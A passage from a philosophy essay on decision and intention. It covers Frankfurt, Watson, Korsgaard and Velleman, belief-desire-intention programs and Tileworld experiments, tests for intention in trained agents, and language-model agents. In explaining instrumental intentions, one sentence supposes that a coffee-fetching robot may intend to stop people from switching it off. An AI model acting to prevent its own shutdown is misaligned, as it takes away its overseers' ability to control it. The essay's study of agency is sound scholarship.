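The result of a decision should survive small changes in what the creature wants or perceives, and it should affect other things the creature does. A second threshold can keep an agent eating, but it doesn't affect the agent's other behavior. How long the result should last depends on the decision. An intention to duck may last less than a second, so a lack of persistence is poor evidence against very short-term decisions.

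These signs are most convincing together. The office worker persists in unlocking the door without having had an open question, and the shopper picks one of several tins without necessarily settling anything for later. *Portia*, the spider that made an hour-long detour, persisted and had already tried other ways of reaching its prey. We don't know whether it compared the detour with anything else before setting out.

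A need can also create the uncertainty that a decision resolves. Shepherd suggests that people become uncertain about what to do when they see no immediate way to meet a need or reach a goal. The starving man at the fork in the path is uncertain in this way. He did not decide to be hungry, but if he compares the river with the woods, settles on the river and keeps walking when the path gets steep, he has decided where to look for food.

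## Whether decided projects rest on ends nobody decided

The boat-builder never decided to be fond of boats. She seems freer than the starving man because her body doesn't need a boat, but if her project rests on a fondness she happened to develop as a child, it may only be a longer and more elaborate version of what the fox does when it is hungry.

This objection can be set out as an argument:

1. Whenever people decide something, they decide in the light of something they already care about.
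2. Either they decided to care about it or they didn't.
3. If they did, they made that earlier decision in the light of something else they already cared about.
4. Nobody has made infinitely many decisions, so the chain ends in something the person cares about without having decided to.
5. So decided projects differ from imposed tasks only in being longer and more complicated.

The boat-builder rings the timber yard because she has decided on oak planks, and she decided on those because she had decided to build a boat. If we ask why she decided to build one, she says she has always loved boats, and there is no earlier decision.

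### Caring before deciding

Someone choosing how to leave a burning building thinks about the stairs and the smoke, not about their desire to get out. According to Darwall's *Desires, Reasons, and Causes* (2003), the philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that the fact that one desires something is never itself a reason to pursue it. If he is right, the boat-builder's reason for building is a fact about the boat, such as that it could take her round the cape. But the argument doesn't need her to think about what she cares about. Her brother knows the same facts about the boat and is not moved by them.

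A harder case is a person who smells an apple pie and goes looking for a piece. Stephen Darwall pointed out in 1983 that this person need not have wanted pie, or anything else to eat, before smelling it. Velleman's *Possibility of Practical Reason* (1996) discusses a version of the premise that allows for this, on which reasons must appeal to a person's desires or to their dispositions to desire. This version seems true, and it also helps the objector, because people decide on their dispositions even less often than on their desires.

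Even choosing an end at random may depend on what a person already cares about. A retired man might list six hobbies, roll a die and take up beekeeping. But he rolled the die because he wanted a hobby, and he left anything he would have hated off the list.

### Deciding to care

People can sometimes decide to start caring about something, although they usually have to do so indirectly. The boat-builder might spend a year with a choir because she wants to love singing. Watson, in *Free Will* (1982), compares cultivating an appetite to jumping out of an aeroplane. You may choose to jump, but you then fall whether or not you still think jumping was a good idea.

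Velleman's *Motivation by Ideal* (2002) describes a pursuit he chose that depended on a motive he hadn't chosen. The desire to stay fit is often too weak to keep people exercising, so they need a further motive, such as competitiveness or a love of nature. Velleman practiced Tae Kwon Do, and his further motive was aggression. He concludes that there is some truth in Freud's theory that drives have only a vague direction until a person invests them in a particular activity.

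This gives the objector some support, because it suggests that the same sort of energy can drive a decided project and an imposed task. But the aggression doesn't explain why Velleman took up Tae Kwon Do, since it could have gone into football or quarrels with colleagues.

Someone can also decide to keep an end she never decided to adopt. At thirty, the boat-builder might have asked herself whether to go on caring about boats, and decided that she would. But she would have made that decision in light of other things she cared about, such as her friends at the harbour, so it only adds a step between her project and the ends it rests on.

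### The end of the chain

The chain does seem to end where the objector says. Nobody is born having decided anything, so a person's earliest decisions must have rested on something she hadn't decided to care about. The things she cares about may support one another (she loves boats partly because she sails with her friends, and loves her friends partly because they sail), but she didn't choose them all before she cared about any of them.

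However, the conclusion doesn't follow. A novelist chooses the words of her novel even though she did not choose her native language. Similarly, the boat-builder's fondness for boats could have led her to buy one, paint them, or crew for a friend at weekends. Her decision in March, not her fondness, explains why she is steaming oak in a shed two years running.

The boat-builder's boat is a project because she decided to build it, and that decision goes on guiding her other plans when she isn't feeling her fondness. It does so regardless of where her ends originally came from. Length and complexity are the wrong things to compare, since ants build elaborate nests apparently without deciding to, and the boat-builder can decide in ten seconds to ring her sister.

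The objector could accept this and reply that it only concerns how people pursue their ends. Perhaps the boat-builder is just more efficient at satisfying a fondness she never chose than the fox is at satisfying its hunger. Answering this requires an account of how an end can be a person's own even if they never decided on it.

### Frankfurt's wanton

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account in 1971, in an essay reprinted in Watson's anthology. It relies on *second-order desires*, which are desires to have or not to have other desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand the patients better, without wanting to take any. Frankfurt gives more importance to *second-order volitions*, which are desires for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A *wanton* has desires but no second-order volitions, so it doesn't care which of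 its desires moves it. Frankfurt classes all non-human animals that have desires, and all very young children, as wantons.

Frankfurt illustrates this with addicts whose craving always leads them to take the drug. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but wants the desire to abstain to prevail. He struggles and fails, and can say that the craving moved him against his will. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but has no preference about which prevails. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt says he takes the drug freely, even though he would have taken it anyway.

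Frankfurt's willing addict helps answer the objector. He didn't decide to have the craving and can't get rid of it, but he has made it his own by endorsing it. If the boat-builder is glad that she loves boats and wants this love to move her, it is hers in the same sense on Frankfurt's account.

But endorsement doesn't distinguish projects from imposed tasks. The boat-builder may be just as glad of her appetite at noon, but she still eats lunch because she is hungry. Decisions don't seem to require endorsement either. Frankfurt says a wanton can reason well and deliberate about how to get what it wants. Suppose the wanton addict can get the drug only from a dealer who visits on Fridays. On Monday he decides to meet the dealer, and then turns down a shift that would have kept him away. He has decided something and planned around it without ever asking whether he wants this craving to move him.

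If such an addict is possible, a creature can make decisions without having ends of its own in Frankfurt's sense. Charles Taylor, in another essay in the anthology, also allows for something like this. Taylor's "simple weigher" puts off lunch in order to both swim and eat. Someone ashamed of overeating instead judges the desire itself unworthy. Taylor thinks only the second person has the depth we expect of a self, but accepts that the simple weigher has reflection, evaluation and will.

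### Watson's objection

A second-order volition is itself a desire, and Watson asks why it should have any special authority. If two desires conflict, adding a desire about them seems only to add another competitor. The boat-builder might want her love of boats to win out over her wish for money, but also want to be the sort of person who is moved by prudence. She could be a wanton about these second-order desires, not caring which prevails. Appealing to a third-order desire would raise the same question again.

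Frankfurt had foreseen this difficulty. He says that when people identify decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Someone who wholeheartedly wants to concentrate on their work needn't form a view about whether they want to want to want this. Watson replies that this might just be an arbitrary refusal to continue the series. If the commitment is what matters, the orders of desire are unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to courses of action. They usually ask what is worth doing rather than which of their desires should move them.

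This seems true of the boat-builder. On the evening she decided, she was comparing a boat with a year of travel and may not have thought about her desires.

Watson distinguishes what people desire from what they value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racket without thinking that this would be good in any way. People's values are the aims and principles they would defend when calm and not deceiving themselves. They can reject some of these values on the basis of others, but they can't reject all of them at once, because they would have no point of view left from which to judge anything.

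Values can come from bodily needs. Most of us value eating partly because we get hungry, and Watson thinks we would lose something if we lived on tasteless capsules and never felt hunger again. So an end that came from nature may still be one that a person would defend.

Watson's account explains why the love of boats is more the boat-builder's own than a sudden urge to kick the steam box, but it doesn't show that she chose her values. In the introduction to the anthology, Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, where a state conditions people from birth, might have all the second-order volitions Frankfurt requires. He admits that his own account faces the same difficulty. A citizen could calmly and sincerely defend whatever the state had trained her to value. It would be odd to deny that she decides where to go on Saturday, even though we might well deny that she governs her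 own life.

### Korsgaard on instinct

In *Fellow Creatures*, Christine Korsgaard (2004) holds that animals can act but only people can choose their ends. She follows Kant in holding that every action involves an *incentive* and a *principle*. An incentive is a perception or thought of something as attractive or threatening, and a principle determines what the agent does about it. For a cat whose principle is to chase small scurrying creatures, a mouse's movement is an incentive to chase it.

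For Korsgaard, an animal's principles are its instincts, in a broad sense that includes what it has learned. A puppy that has met a porcupine and a beehive learns to see both as things to avoid. Seeing them this way does more than cause the puppy to move. The smell of a baking pie can make a person salivate or go to the kitchen, but only going to the kitchen is an action, because the person takes that response to be appropriate. Korsgaard thinks animals have a simpler version of this sense that a response is called for, although it is hard to say exactly what that version is.

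Kohler (2021), in *On Christine Korsgaard, Kantianism, and animals*, explains Korsgaard's account of animal action in *Self-Constitution* (2009). On this account, if incentives directly caused an animal's movements, the animal would not be acting. But its instincts are part of what it is, so when it acts on them, the animal itself acts. It can also choose between two hiding places, but it has no control over what makes a hiding place worth choosing, so it chooses means but not ends.

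On Korsgaard's view, people are aware of their fear and of how it inclines them to run, so they can ask whether they should. Even someone in great danger can refuse to treat the danger as a reason to hide, fight or flee. Korsgaard could therefore agree that the boat-builder never decided to love boats, but reply that this love is only an incentive. The boat-builder still has to adopt the principle of acting on it, which the fox never has to do with its hunger.

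But if she decides whether she should by consulting something else she cares about, the chain of justification continues. Korsgaard, following Kant, says she asks whether doing this act for the sake of this end could work as a general principle. Because that is a test rather than another thing she happens to care about, the chain might end there.

Even if it does, a test can only pass or reject what people bring to it. It might rule out stealing the oak, but it wouldn't suggest building a boat, and a year of travel would presumably pass too. Ally (2025) also questions the test itself, arguing in *Action, Reason and Will* that Korsgaard can't derive the moral law from the fact that we have to think of ourselves as free when we deliberate. So Korsgaard describes well something that people can do and foxes probably can't, but the boat-builder's ends still depend on what she happened to love.

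### Whether the agent disappears

Another worry, which David Velleman raised in 1992, is that if a fondness for boats causes the sawing, the boat-builder has nothing left to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Velleman argued that people can apparently disown any of the ordinary attitudes that cause their actions, as the unwilling addict disowns his craving. If such attitudes can move someone who has disowned them, then a movement they cause doesn't necessarily come from the person. Jennifer Hornsby's *Agency and Alienation* quotes Velleman's description of the problem as that of "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

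Velleman's solution is to look for an attitude that the agent can't disown, and to count what it does as the agent's doing. He proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Someone who asks whether there is good reason to keep this desire is already acting on it. When the boat-builder's love of boats and her wish for money favor different choices, this desire would add its strength to whichever motive she has better reason to act on.

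In a passage quoted by the philosopher Phil Clark, Velleman accepts that a reason must be able to engage a motive that the agent has or could reach by sound deliberation, so he doesn't claim that people create their ends from nothing. The regress would still end in a desire nobody decided to have, but a creature must have that desire to be an agent in Velleman's sense, so it would hardly be an alien force. Ally objects that Velleman's account of agency seems inconsistent with genuine self-determination. But if self-determination means having chosen all of one's motives, no account could provide it.

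Alfred Mele thinks that Velleman is looking for something we don't need. Desires don't deliberate, decide or act as agents do, so a desire could be the agent only metaphorically. Mele also thinks that someone can take part in an action without identifying with its motive. The unwilling addict walks to the dealer's house, counts out the money and takes the drug. He acts badly by his own standards, but he is still the one acting, just as a pianist whose nerves ruin a sonata is still playing it.

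McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, gives a further reason to doubt that a desire needs reflection to make a movement the creature's own. If there is a problem about how a desire inside a creature can make the creature itself move, it arises for a bear reaching for food as much as for a person keeping a promise, and giving the bear higher-order desires wouldn't solve it. McAdam compares an animal to a football team. When a receiver carries the ball into the end zone, the whole team scores, because of the receiver's role in the team. Similarly, if the role of desire is to track what is good for an animal and make the animal pursue it, then a movement that desire causes is the animal's own.

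The two causes also may not compete. Himmelreich's *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem* compares the worry to an older one in the philosophy of mind, about whether physical causes leave anything for mental ones to cause. One reply to the older worry is to deny that one cause excludes the other. If we give the same reply here, we could say that her love of boats caused the sawing and that she also did it herself.

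Mele's reply seems the best. It also applies to the fox, because if an addict moved by a craving is still the one acting, a fox moved by hunger can be too. So even if every project did rest on an undecided end, as the objector says, it wouldn't follow that nobody builds the boat.

### A computer that suppresses its desires by chance

O'Brien requires an intentional agent to have some independence from the desires that biology or a designer has given it. O'Brien says that a creature would be more like a "site" of causal processes than a source of them if it had only such desires and only information from its surroundings could suppress them. An intentional agent should therefore be able to suppress a desire without its immediate environment determining that it does so.

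O'Brien then imagines a computer that seems to meet this condition. Its designer has given it something like a desire. Whenever the computer is in a certain informational state, there is an 80% chance that it suppresses the desire and a 20% chance that the desire guides what it does. Neither the designer nor the surroundings determine which happens each time. But it isn't clear that the computer itself controls its behaviour, so O'Brien considers a further condition, that an intentional agent must be able to exercise control.

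The example shows that chance is the wrong kind of independence. If the boat-builder used the same method to resist her wish to go swimming, with an 80% chance of success each afternoon, she would get through five working days without a swim only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and then only by luck. Independence of the right kind would mean that she stays in the shed because her sister is coming and the oak is already in the steam box.

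O'Brien asks only for a degree of independence in producing behaviour. The boat-builder has that if her plans can restrain a desire she has now, even if those plans come from a love of boats that she never chose. By this standard, knowing that a designer gave an AI system its goal, through training or instruction, wouldn't settle whether the system is an intentional agent. We would also have to know what, if anything, lets it hold back from pursuing that goal.

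### A hunger striker

Suppose a prisoner decides on Sunday to refuse food until the prison lets his sick cellmate see a doctor. He tells the guards, writes to a newspaper and gives away the biscuits he had been saving, because he expects to be tempted. On Wednesday a guard brings him a tray of food he likes. The prisoner is much hungrier than he was on Sunday, but he sends it back.

Keramati and Gutkin's imaginary creature would find a meal more rewarding the hungrier it was, so with no other deficits, it would find the tray harder to refuse each day. Sending the tray back doesn't bring any of the prisoner's bodily variables closer to its set point. His behaviour on Wednesday makes sense only given what he decided on Sunday and what he hopes the prison will do next week.

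Refusing food isn't enough to show this. The fox also leaves its meal when a dog appears, because one need outweighs another, and a person may stop eating because of illness or a compulsion they would love to be rid of. We learn more from what would make the prisoner end his strike. He would continue it if a pill took away his hunger, but he would eat at lunchtime if the doctor came on Thursday morning.

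Watson describes two men who abstain from sex. One thinks sex is worth having but a celibate life is better, so he sees himself as giving something up. The other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no loss. The prisoner is like the first man, because he thinks the food on the tray would be good to eat. His project overrides his hunger without his having to regard the hunger as worthless or foreign to him.

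The prisoner's need for his cellmate to be well, even one stronger than his hunger, wouldn't explain why he refuses food when doing so does nothing directly for his cellmate, or why he gave away his biscuits on Sunday. A defender of drives might appeal to such a need, and researchers have built artificial agents whose needs depend partly on another agent's state. But to explain what the prisoner does, we have to add that he expects the strike to put pressure on the prison and that he had settled on it before the temptation came. The explanation then includes a plan, whatever we call the motive behind it.

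The hunger striker still needs to eat to live, and his strike puts pressure on the prison only because he does. If he gives in on the ninth day, he may still have intended to go on, since, as Frankfurt notes, people can have a settled intention and still act on a stronger desire. Holding out wouldn't show that he chose his deepest ends. He may have grown attached to his cellmate without ever deciding to, and anger at the guards may keep him going at night. But with the same attachment and anger, he could have started a petition instead.

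## How programs are built with intentions and tested for them

We have to infer the hunger striker's plan from what he says and does, but some computer programs store their plan as a list of steps that a programmer can read. Engineers have written such programs since the 1980s, often drawing on Bratman's theory of intention. Most AI systems now learn their behaviour from data and contain nothing labelled an intention, so we need a test to find out what, if anything, they intend.

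### Programs that store their intentions

In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) explain why a program might need to store intentions. Their example is an air traffic management system that was then on trial at Sydney airport. It estimates when each aircraft will arrive, works out the best order for landing them and sends instructions to the pilots. It needs information about conditions such as the wind, and objectives such as landing one flight at 19:00 and another at 19:01.

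The wind may change while the system is working out the order, or while the aircraft are following it. If the system recalculated the order after every change, it would spend most of its time calculating, and the wind might change again before it finished. If it never recalculated, it might keep directing aircraft by an order that no longer worked. Rao and Georgeff therefore have the system store its chosen course of action and limit how often it reconsiders it. They call the information the system stores its beliefs, the objectives its desires, and the course of action its intentions, so the design is called the *belief-desire-intention architecture*. The names don't show that the program really believes or intends anything, since its beliefs, for instance, may just be a database.

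Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, set out the cycle that such a program repeats. It is easiest to follow in Tileworld, a simulated grid from Pollack and Ringuette's *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), in which an agent takes tiles to holes while holes appear and disappear. In Schut and Wooldridge's simpler version, the agent only has to reach the holes. Suppose it is heading for a hole five squares to the south:

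1. The agent observes the grid and updates its beliefs. A new hole has appeared two squares to the east.
2. It works out whether to reconsider its intention. If not, it goes straight to step 5.
3. It lists its options, which are now the southern hole and the eastern one.
4. It adopts the nearer hole as its intention. Its old plan leads south, so it makes a new one, which is to move east twice.
5. It takes the first step of its plan, crosses that step off and returns to step 1.

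A *bold* agent doesn't reconsider until it has finished its plan, so it would walk south until it reached the hole or the place where the hole had been. A *cautious* agent reconsiders before every step.

### Choice with commitment

A designer also has to specify when a program may drop an intention. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, made this part of their definition of intention. They begin with a *persistent goal*, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, write roughly as follows:

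$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{P-GOAL}(x,p)\equiv\ &\text{CHOOSE}(x,\text{LATER}\,p)\ \wedge\ \text{BEL}(x,\neg p)\ \wedge\\
&\text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,p)\vee\text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p),\ \neg\text{CHOOSE}(x,\text{LATER}\,p)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line means that the agent x has chosen for p to become true later and believes that p isn't true yet. The second line is the commitment that x will keep this choice at least until x comes to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true.

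An intention to do an action a is a persistent goal of a particular kind:

$$\text{INTEND}(x,a)\equiv\text{P-GOAL}\big(x,\ \text{DONE}(x,\ \text{BEL}(x,\text{HAPPENS}\ a)?\,;\,a)\big)$$

The question mark indicates a condition that must hold, and the semicolon means "and then". In words, x is committed to having done a just after believing that a was about to happen. Requiring this belief excludes accidents. If the boat-builder leans on a lever and the boat unexpectedly slides into the water, she has launched it, but she hasn't carried out her intention to launch it.

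Munindar Singh pointed out in 1992 that the definition has odd consequences. One is that nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. When the boat-builder has just hit a nail, she can't have the persistent goal of having just hit a nail, because she would have to believe that she hadn't. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend an action together with an expected result. She intends her second blow to drive the nail deeper, so she is committed to something that isn't true yet.

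In this simple form, the definition also makes intentions too hard to drop. If a doctor tells the boat-builder that oak dust is ruining her lungs, she would have to continue because she can still finish the boat. Rao and Georgeff allow for different kinds of agent. A *blindly committed* agent refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. A *single-minded* agent drops a commitment when a change in its beliefs requires it, and an *open-minded* agent also drops one when its desires change. The boat-builder should be open-minded, since the doctor's news changes what she wants without making the boat impossible to finish.

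### What commitment is worth

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents that reconsidered often with agents that rarely did, and found support for commitment as a strategy. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a more complicated world, where agents also had to refuel and could score higher by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 time steps for each combination.

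The most committed agents generally scored higher than the least committed ones. For five of the rates, the table gives the t-statistic, which measures this difference relative to the variation between runs. A value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Rate of change | t-statistic |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 5.73 |
| 20 | 7.00 |
| 40 | 3.16 |
| 60 | 0.71 |

Commitment helped most when the world changed at an intermediate rate, and it never hurt. When the world changes slowly, few new options come up and there is plenty of time to consider them. As change speeds up, an agent that stops to consider every option loses more time. But it also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so missing a good opportunity matters more. At the fastest rate, both kinds of agent did very badly.

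Schut and Wooldridge found that too much commitment can hurt performance. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps. When planning took no time, cautious agents overtook bold ones once the rate of change reached about 28, though the two studies' rates aren't directly comparable. When planning took four time steps, the cautious agents' performance suffered the most. This makes sense because an agent that can plan instantly loses little by reconsidering. Also, Pollack's committed agents could consider a new option if it looked important enough, whereas a bold agent ignores everything until its plan is finished.

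Schut and Wooldridge also built an agent that chooses when to reconsider. It divides the average distance to a square on the grid by the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated, and reconsiders only if its intended hole is further away than the result. If the average distance is 10 and an estimated two holes have appeared, the result is 5, so the agent keeps going towards a hole 4 squares away but reconsiders if the hole is 7 squares away. When planning took no time, this agent did better than the bold and cautious agents at every rate of change.

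The agent relies on a rough estimate to decide whether to compare holes, much as Bratman says that people rely on habits.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

A neural network that has learned a task may contain millions of numbers, and there is usually no obvious place to look for its intentions. Belief-desire-intention programs don't show where to look, because their designers put the intentions in. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, therefore define intention by the reasons for which an agent acts. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

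More precisely, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would become at least as good for the agent as the first if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for bringing coffee and loses 2 for the trip to the kitchen. On its way it wakes the dog, which doesn't affect its score.

| What we guarantee | Score for going | Score for staying | Does the robot intend it? |
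|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 | – |
| The coffee arrives | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| The dog wakes up | 8 | 0 | No |

The condition in symbols, slightly simplified, is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[U_{Y_{\pi}}\big]$$

The left side of the inequality is the agent's expected score from what it actually does, π. The right side is its expected score from an alternative, π̂, if the outcomes Y were still the same as under π. For the coffee example, this gives 8 ≤ 10. The agent also intends the steps it needs to reach its goal. A coffee robot may intend to get the beans, work the machine and stop people from switching it off.

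People often have several reasons for doing something, so Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that meets the condition. In one of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 6, so she gains 6 by giving. If we guaranteed her one benefit, keeping the money would be worth only 4, and she would still give. If we guaranteed her any two, keeping it would be worth 8, and she would not give. Each benefit belongs to a smallest sufficient pair, so she intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because it is worth nothing to her and so never belongs to such a pair.

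A program doesn't intend a result it gets by luck, either. If someone falls asleep with a video app running, the program that recommends the videos may get credit for hours of viewing. It didn't intend those hours, because they would have been the same whatever it recommended.

We usually don't know what a learned system values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition, in which we guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always does what is best for it, whatever we change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

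Ward and colleagues tested agents that had learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Some agents had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of such an agent, it ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, so it probably didn't intend to get the coin. Agents that had trained with coins in many places took the coin and no longer headed for the end. The researchers note that they couldn't check every combination of outcomes. Strictly, the first result shows only that getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for running to the end.

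This test resembles Heyes and Dickinson's instrumental criterion, under which an animal should change its behaviour when its action no longer affects the outcome. With both, we may change more of the situation than we meant to. If a fox runs away when we leave a dead vole beside it, it may be reacting only to the smell of our hands.

### The intention quotient

We can't always change the situation and try again. After a driverless car hits a pedestrian, for instance, we may want to know whether the collision was an accident. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes two measures for such cases, *agency* and the *intention quotient*. Using a model of the situation, we calculate three probabilities of the collision: the highest and the lowest that any way of driving could have produced, and the one that the car's actual way of driving produced.

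$$\text{agency}=P_{\max}-P_{\min}\qquad\qquad \text{intention quotient}=\frac{P_{\text{actual}}-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}}$$

Suppose the car would have had a 90% chance of hitting the pedestrian if it had tried to, and a 10% chance if it had done its best to avoid them. Its agency is the difference, 0.8. If its actual driving gave a 20% chance, the intention quotient is 0.1/0.8, or about 0.13, which suggests an accident. If its driving gave an 82% chance, the quotient is 0.9, which begins to suggest intent. But if the pedestrian jumped out so suddenly that the chance was between 94% and 96% whatever the car did, its agency is only 0.02, and the quotient is very weak evidence either way.

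The quotient is useful when outcomes are uncertain, because it doesn't depend on whether the event happened. A car that drove at someone and narrowly missed would still have a high quotient. However, the quotient doesn't separate what an agent is trying to do from a side effect. Ward and colleagues describe a man called Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If the fire was certain to destroy the car, and the car would have been safe without it, Bob's quotient for destroying the car is 1. Yet he had no interest in the car, and by their definition he didn't intend to destroy it.

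### A thermostat and a fox

Suppose a thermostat switches the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. The room is at 17 degrees, so the heating is on. If we light a stove and the room warms up, the thermostat switches the heating off. Its behaviour changes when we supply the outcome by other means, so it apparently intends to warm the room. It also does well on the intention quotient, scoring 1 if the room has a 95% chance of reaching 20 degrees within the hour with the heating on and a 5% chance with it off.

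Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition may apply to a very broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. A fixed rule is not enough to exclude the thermostat, because a trained CoinRun agent may also have a fixed rule for turning what it sees into movements. If we count the agent's change of direction as a change in behaviour, we should also count the change in the thermostat's output.

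The imaginary fox also passes. Suppose it is 6 short of food and 3 short of rest, as in the earlier example, and that digging for a vole adds 0.5 to its tiredness. Digging and eating reduces its total drive by 1.39, while lying still doesn't reduce it. If a vole were certain to arrive anyway, lying still would reduce it by 1.71. So the fox digs with the intention of getting a vole. It doesn't intend to scatter soil, because lying still would be no better if the soil were scattered anyway.

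These results depend on a guarantee that the system can detect. If somebody is certain to light the stove in ten minutes, the thermostat still switches the heating on now. If a keeper is certain to bring a meal at noon, the fox still digs at eleven, unless it has learned to recognise a sign that the keeper is coming. The boat-builder, however, can cancel Thursday's steaming if her sister phones on Monday to say that she has found planks already bent to the right shape, even if nobody has ever phoned her about planks before.

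The thermostat and the fox would fail a test with news like this. But a creature could pass it just by having desires and beliefs about the future, without having decided on anything.

### Goals and plans

Both tests detect goals, not intentions in the planning sense. Ward and colleagues say that their notion is distinct from intentions for the future. It concerns the intention with which an agent acts, one of the three forms that Anscombe distinguished.

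A choice between equally good options shows the difference. Suppose the boat-builder could just as well bend her planks on Friday but has settled on Thursday. If we treat the day as a separate outcome, it adds nothing to what she gains, so under the causal test she intends only to end up with bent planks. But she also intends to bend them on Thursday, and has arranged her week around it.

Ward and colleagues reply to a related concern by defining the intention with which an agent chooses a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation. They say that this commits the agent's future decisions. This doesn't seem to be commitment in Bratman's sense, since the thermostat also has a rule covering every future temperature without ever having had to settle what to do.

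To find intentions in the planning sense, we would have to look at what happens between choosing and acting. We could let an agent choose between two equally good tasks, wait, and then make the other slightly better. An agent with an intention should usually stick to its choice. An agent with only a latch would too, so we should also check whether the agent looks for a tool it will need only for the chosen task, or rejects a third task that would clash with it.

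A Tileworld agent would do only moderately well on this test. Its stored intention makes it plan a route, and a bold agent ignores other holes on the way. But in Schut and Wooldridge's version the agent has only one intention at a time, so it never has to make several fit together. A cautious agent also chooses a hole again before every step, so its stored intention has little effect.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) points out that having an intention doesn't settle when to act on it. Within a few minutes, an assistant program that looks after someone's work, messages and health might detect a serious fault at work, several messages about a school event and signs that its user has been sitting still for hours. It might report the fault at once, mention the sitting at the next pause and summarise the messages in the evening. But if one of the messages was about a child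 on the way to hospital, the program should report that first. Ferreira calls deciding whether, when and how to act the *activation problem*. The paper proposes scenarios for testing how well programs handle it but reports no results.

This is a useful addition to the tests because Ward and colleagues' method starts from something the agent is already doing. But it doesn't test for intentions alone, since the fox also chooses between eating, sleeping and running away by comparing drives. It would show that an intention was involved only if the assistant were acting on something it had decided earlier, such as to remind its user at six to take some medicine.

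### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett would object to looking for anything behind the thermostat's or the fox's behaviour. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We can use the laws of physics, or we can consider what it was designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. We can also take the *intentional stance*, which means working out what it ought to believe and want, then expecting it to act accordingly. Most of us would predict a chess computer's moves this way. We can't follow its calculations, but we can see that it will probably save its queen.

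On Dennett's view, to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively. A thermostat barely qualifies, because although we can say that it wants the room at 20 degrees, other descriptions fit its states about equally well. The same device could control the water in a tank. If we gave it cameras and a way to order fuel, and made its behaviour depend on whether anyone was at home, fewer descriptions would fit. Dennett thought there was no point at which such a device would suddenly begin to have real beliefs.

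Realists reply that something can behave exactly as if it had intentions without having any. Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up a sensible reply to every possible conversation so far. A similar machine could look up a sensible movement for every possible history of events. It would turn up for a Thursday appointment and refuse to go sailing instead, but it would never have decided to do so. Dennett could answer that such a table would be far too large to build, so anything we meet that behaves this way must work differently. This is probably true, but it only shows that if we can predict something's behavior by assuming it has intentions, we have good evidence that it does. Being predictable in this way is still not the same as having intentions.

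Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, applies this debate to AI. Whether a system believes or intends something depends on how it is disposed to act, according to dispositionalist views, or on what it represents internally, according to representationalist views. Ward takes the intentional stance because it lets us describe systems precisely without first settling this dispute. He treats two conditions for agency as essentially equivalent: the system can usefully be described as having beliefs and goals, and it adapts robustly to pursue coherent goals in a range of general environments.

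A system can meet one of these conditions more fully than the other. It is very useful to describe a chess program as wanting to win, but the program adapts only to what happens on the board. Ward allows for this by treating agency as a matter of degree. The second condition is also better at excluding thermostats, since a thermostat can only leave the heating on if the boiler breaks or a window is open.

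An intention in the planning sense is a state that does a certain job over time, so the realist seems to be right that it matters whether an agent has such a state. In a Tileworld agent, we can check for one directly by replacing the stored hole with another and seeing whether the agent makes a new plan and changes course. In a trained network, we would first have to find the state to replace.

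## Whether language-model agents decide or only respond

Suppose a librarian asks an AI agent to move her catalogue to new software by Friday. The agent writes a plan, finds that the old records give dates in three formats, and writes a program to convert them. It sets aside forty records it can't read and returns to them some hours later. It never eats, sleeps or tires.

A language-model agent combines a *language model*, a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, with software that lets it run programs and save files. Such agents can do long pieces of work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the tasks they can complete by how long a person would take to do them, and says the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such tests favour clear-cut tasks, and uses data from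 inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks agents can complete in real research are much shorter than METR's charts suggest.

The librarian's agent seems to have a project but no needs, the reverse of the fox. The computers it runs on need electricity and cooling, but a shortage of either creates no drive in the agent to get more. So no drive explains its work, and a decision doesn't obviously explain it either, because the librarian assigned the project.

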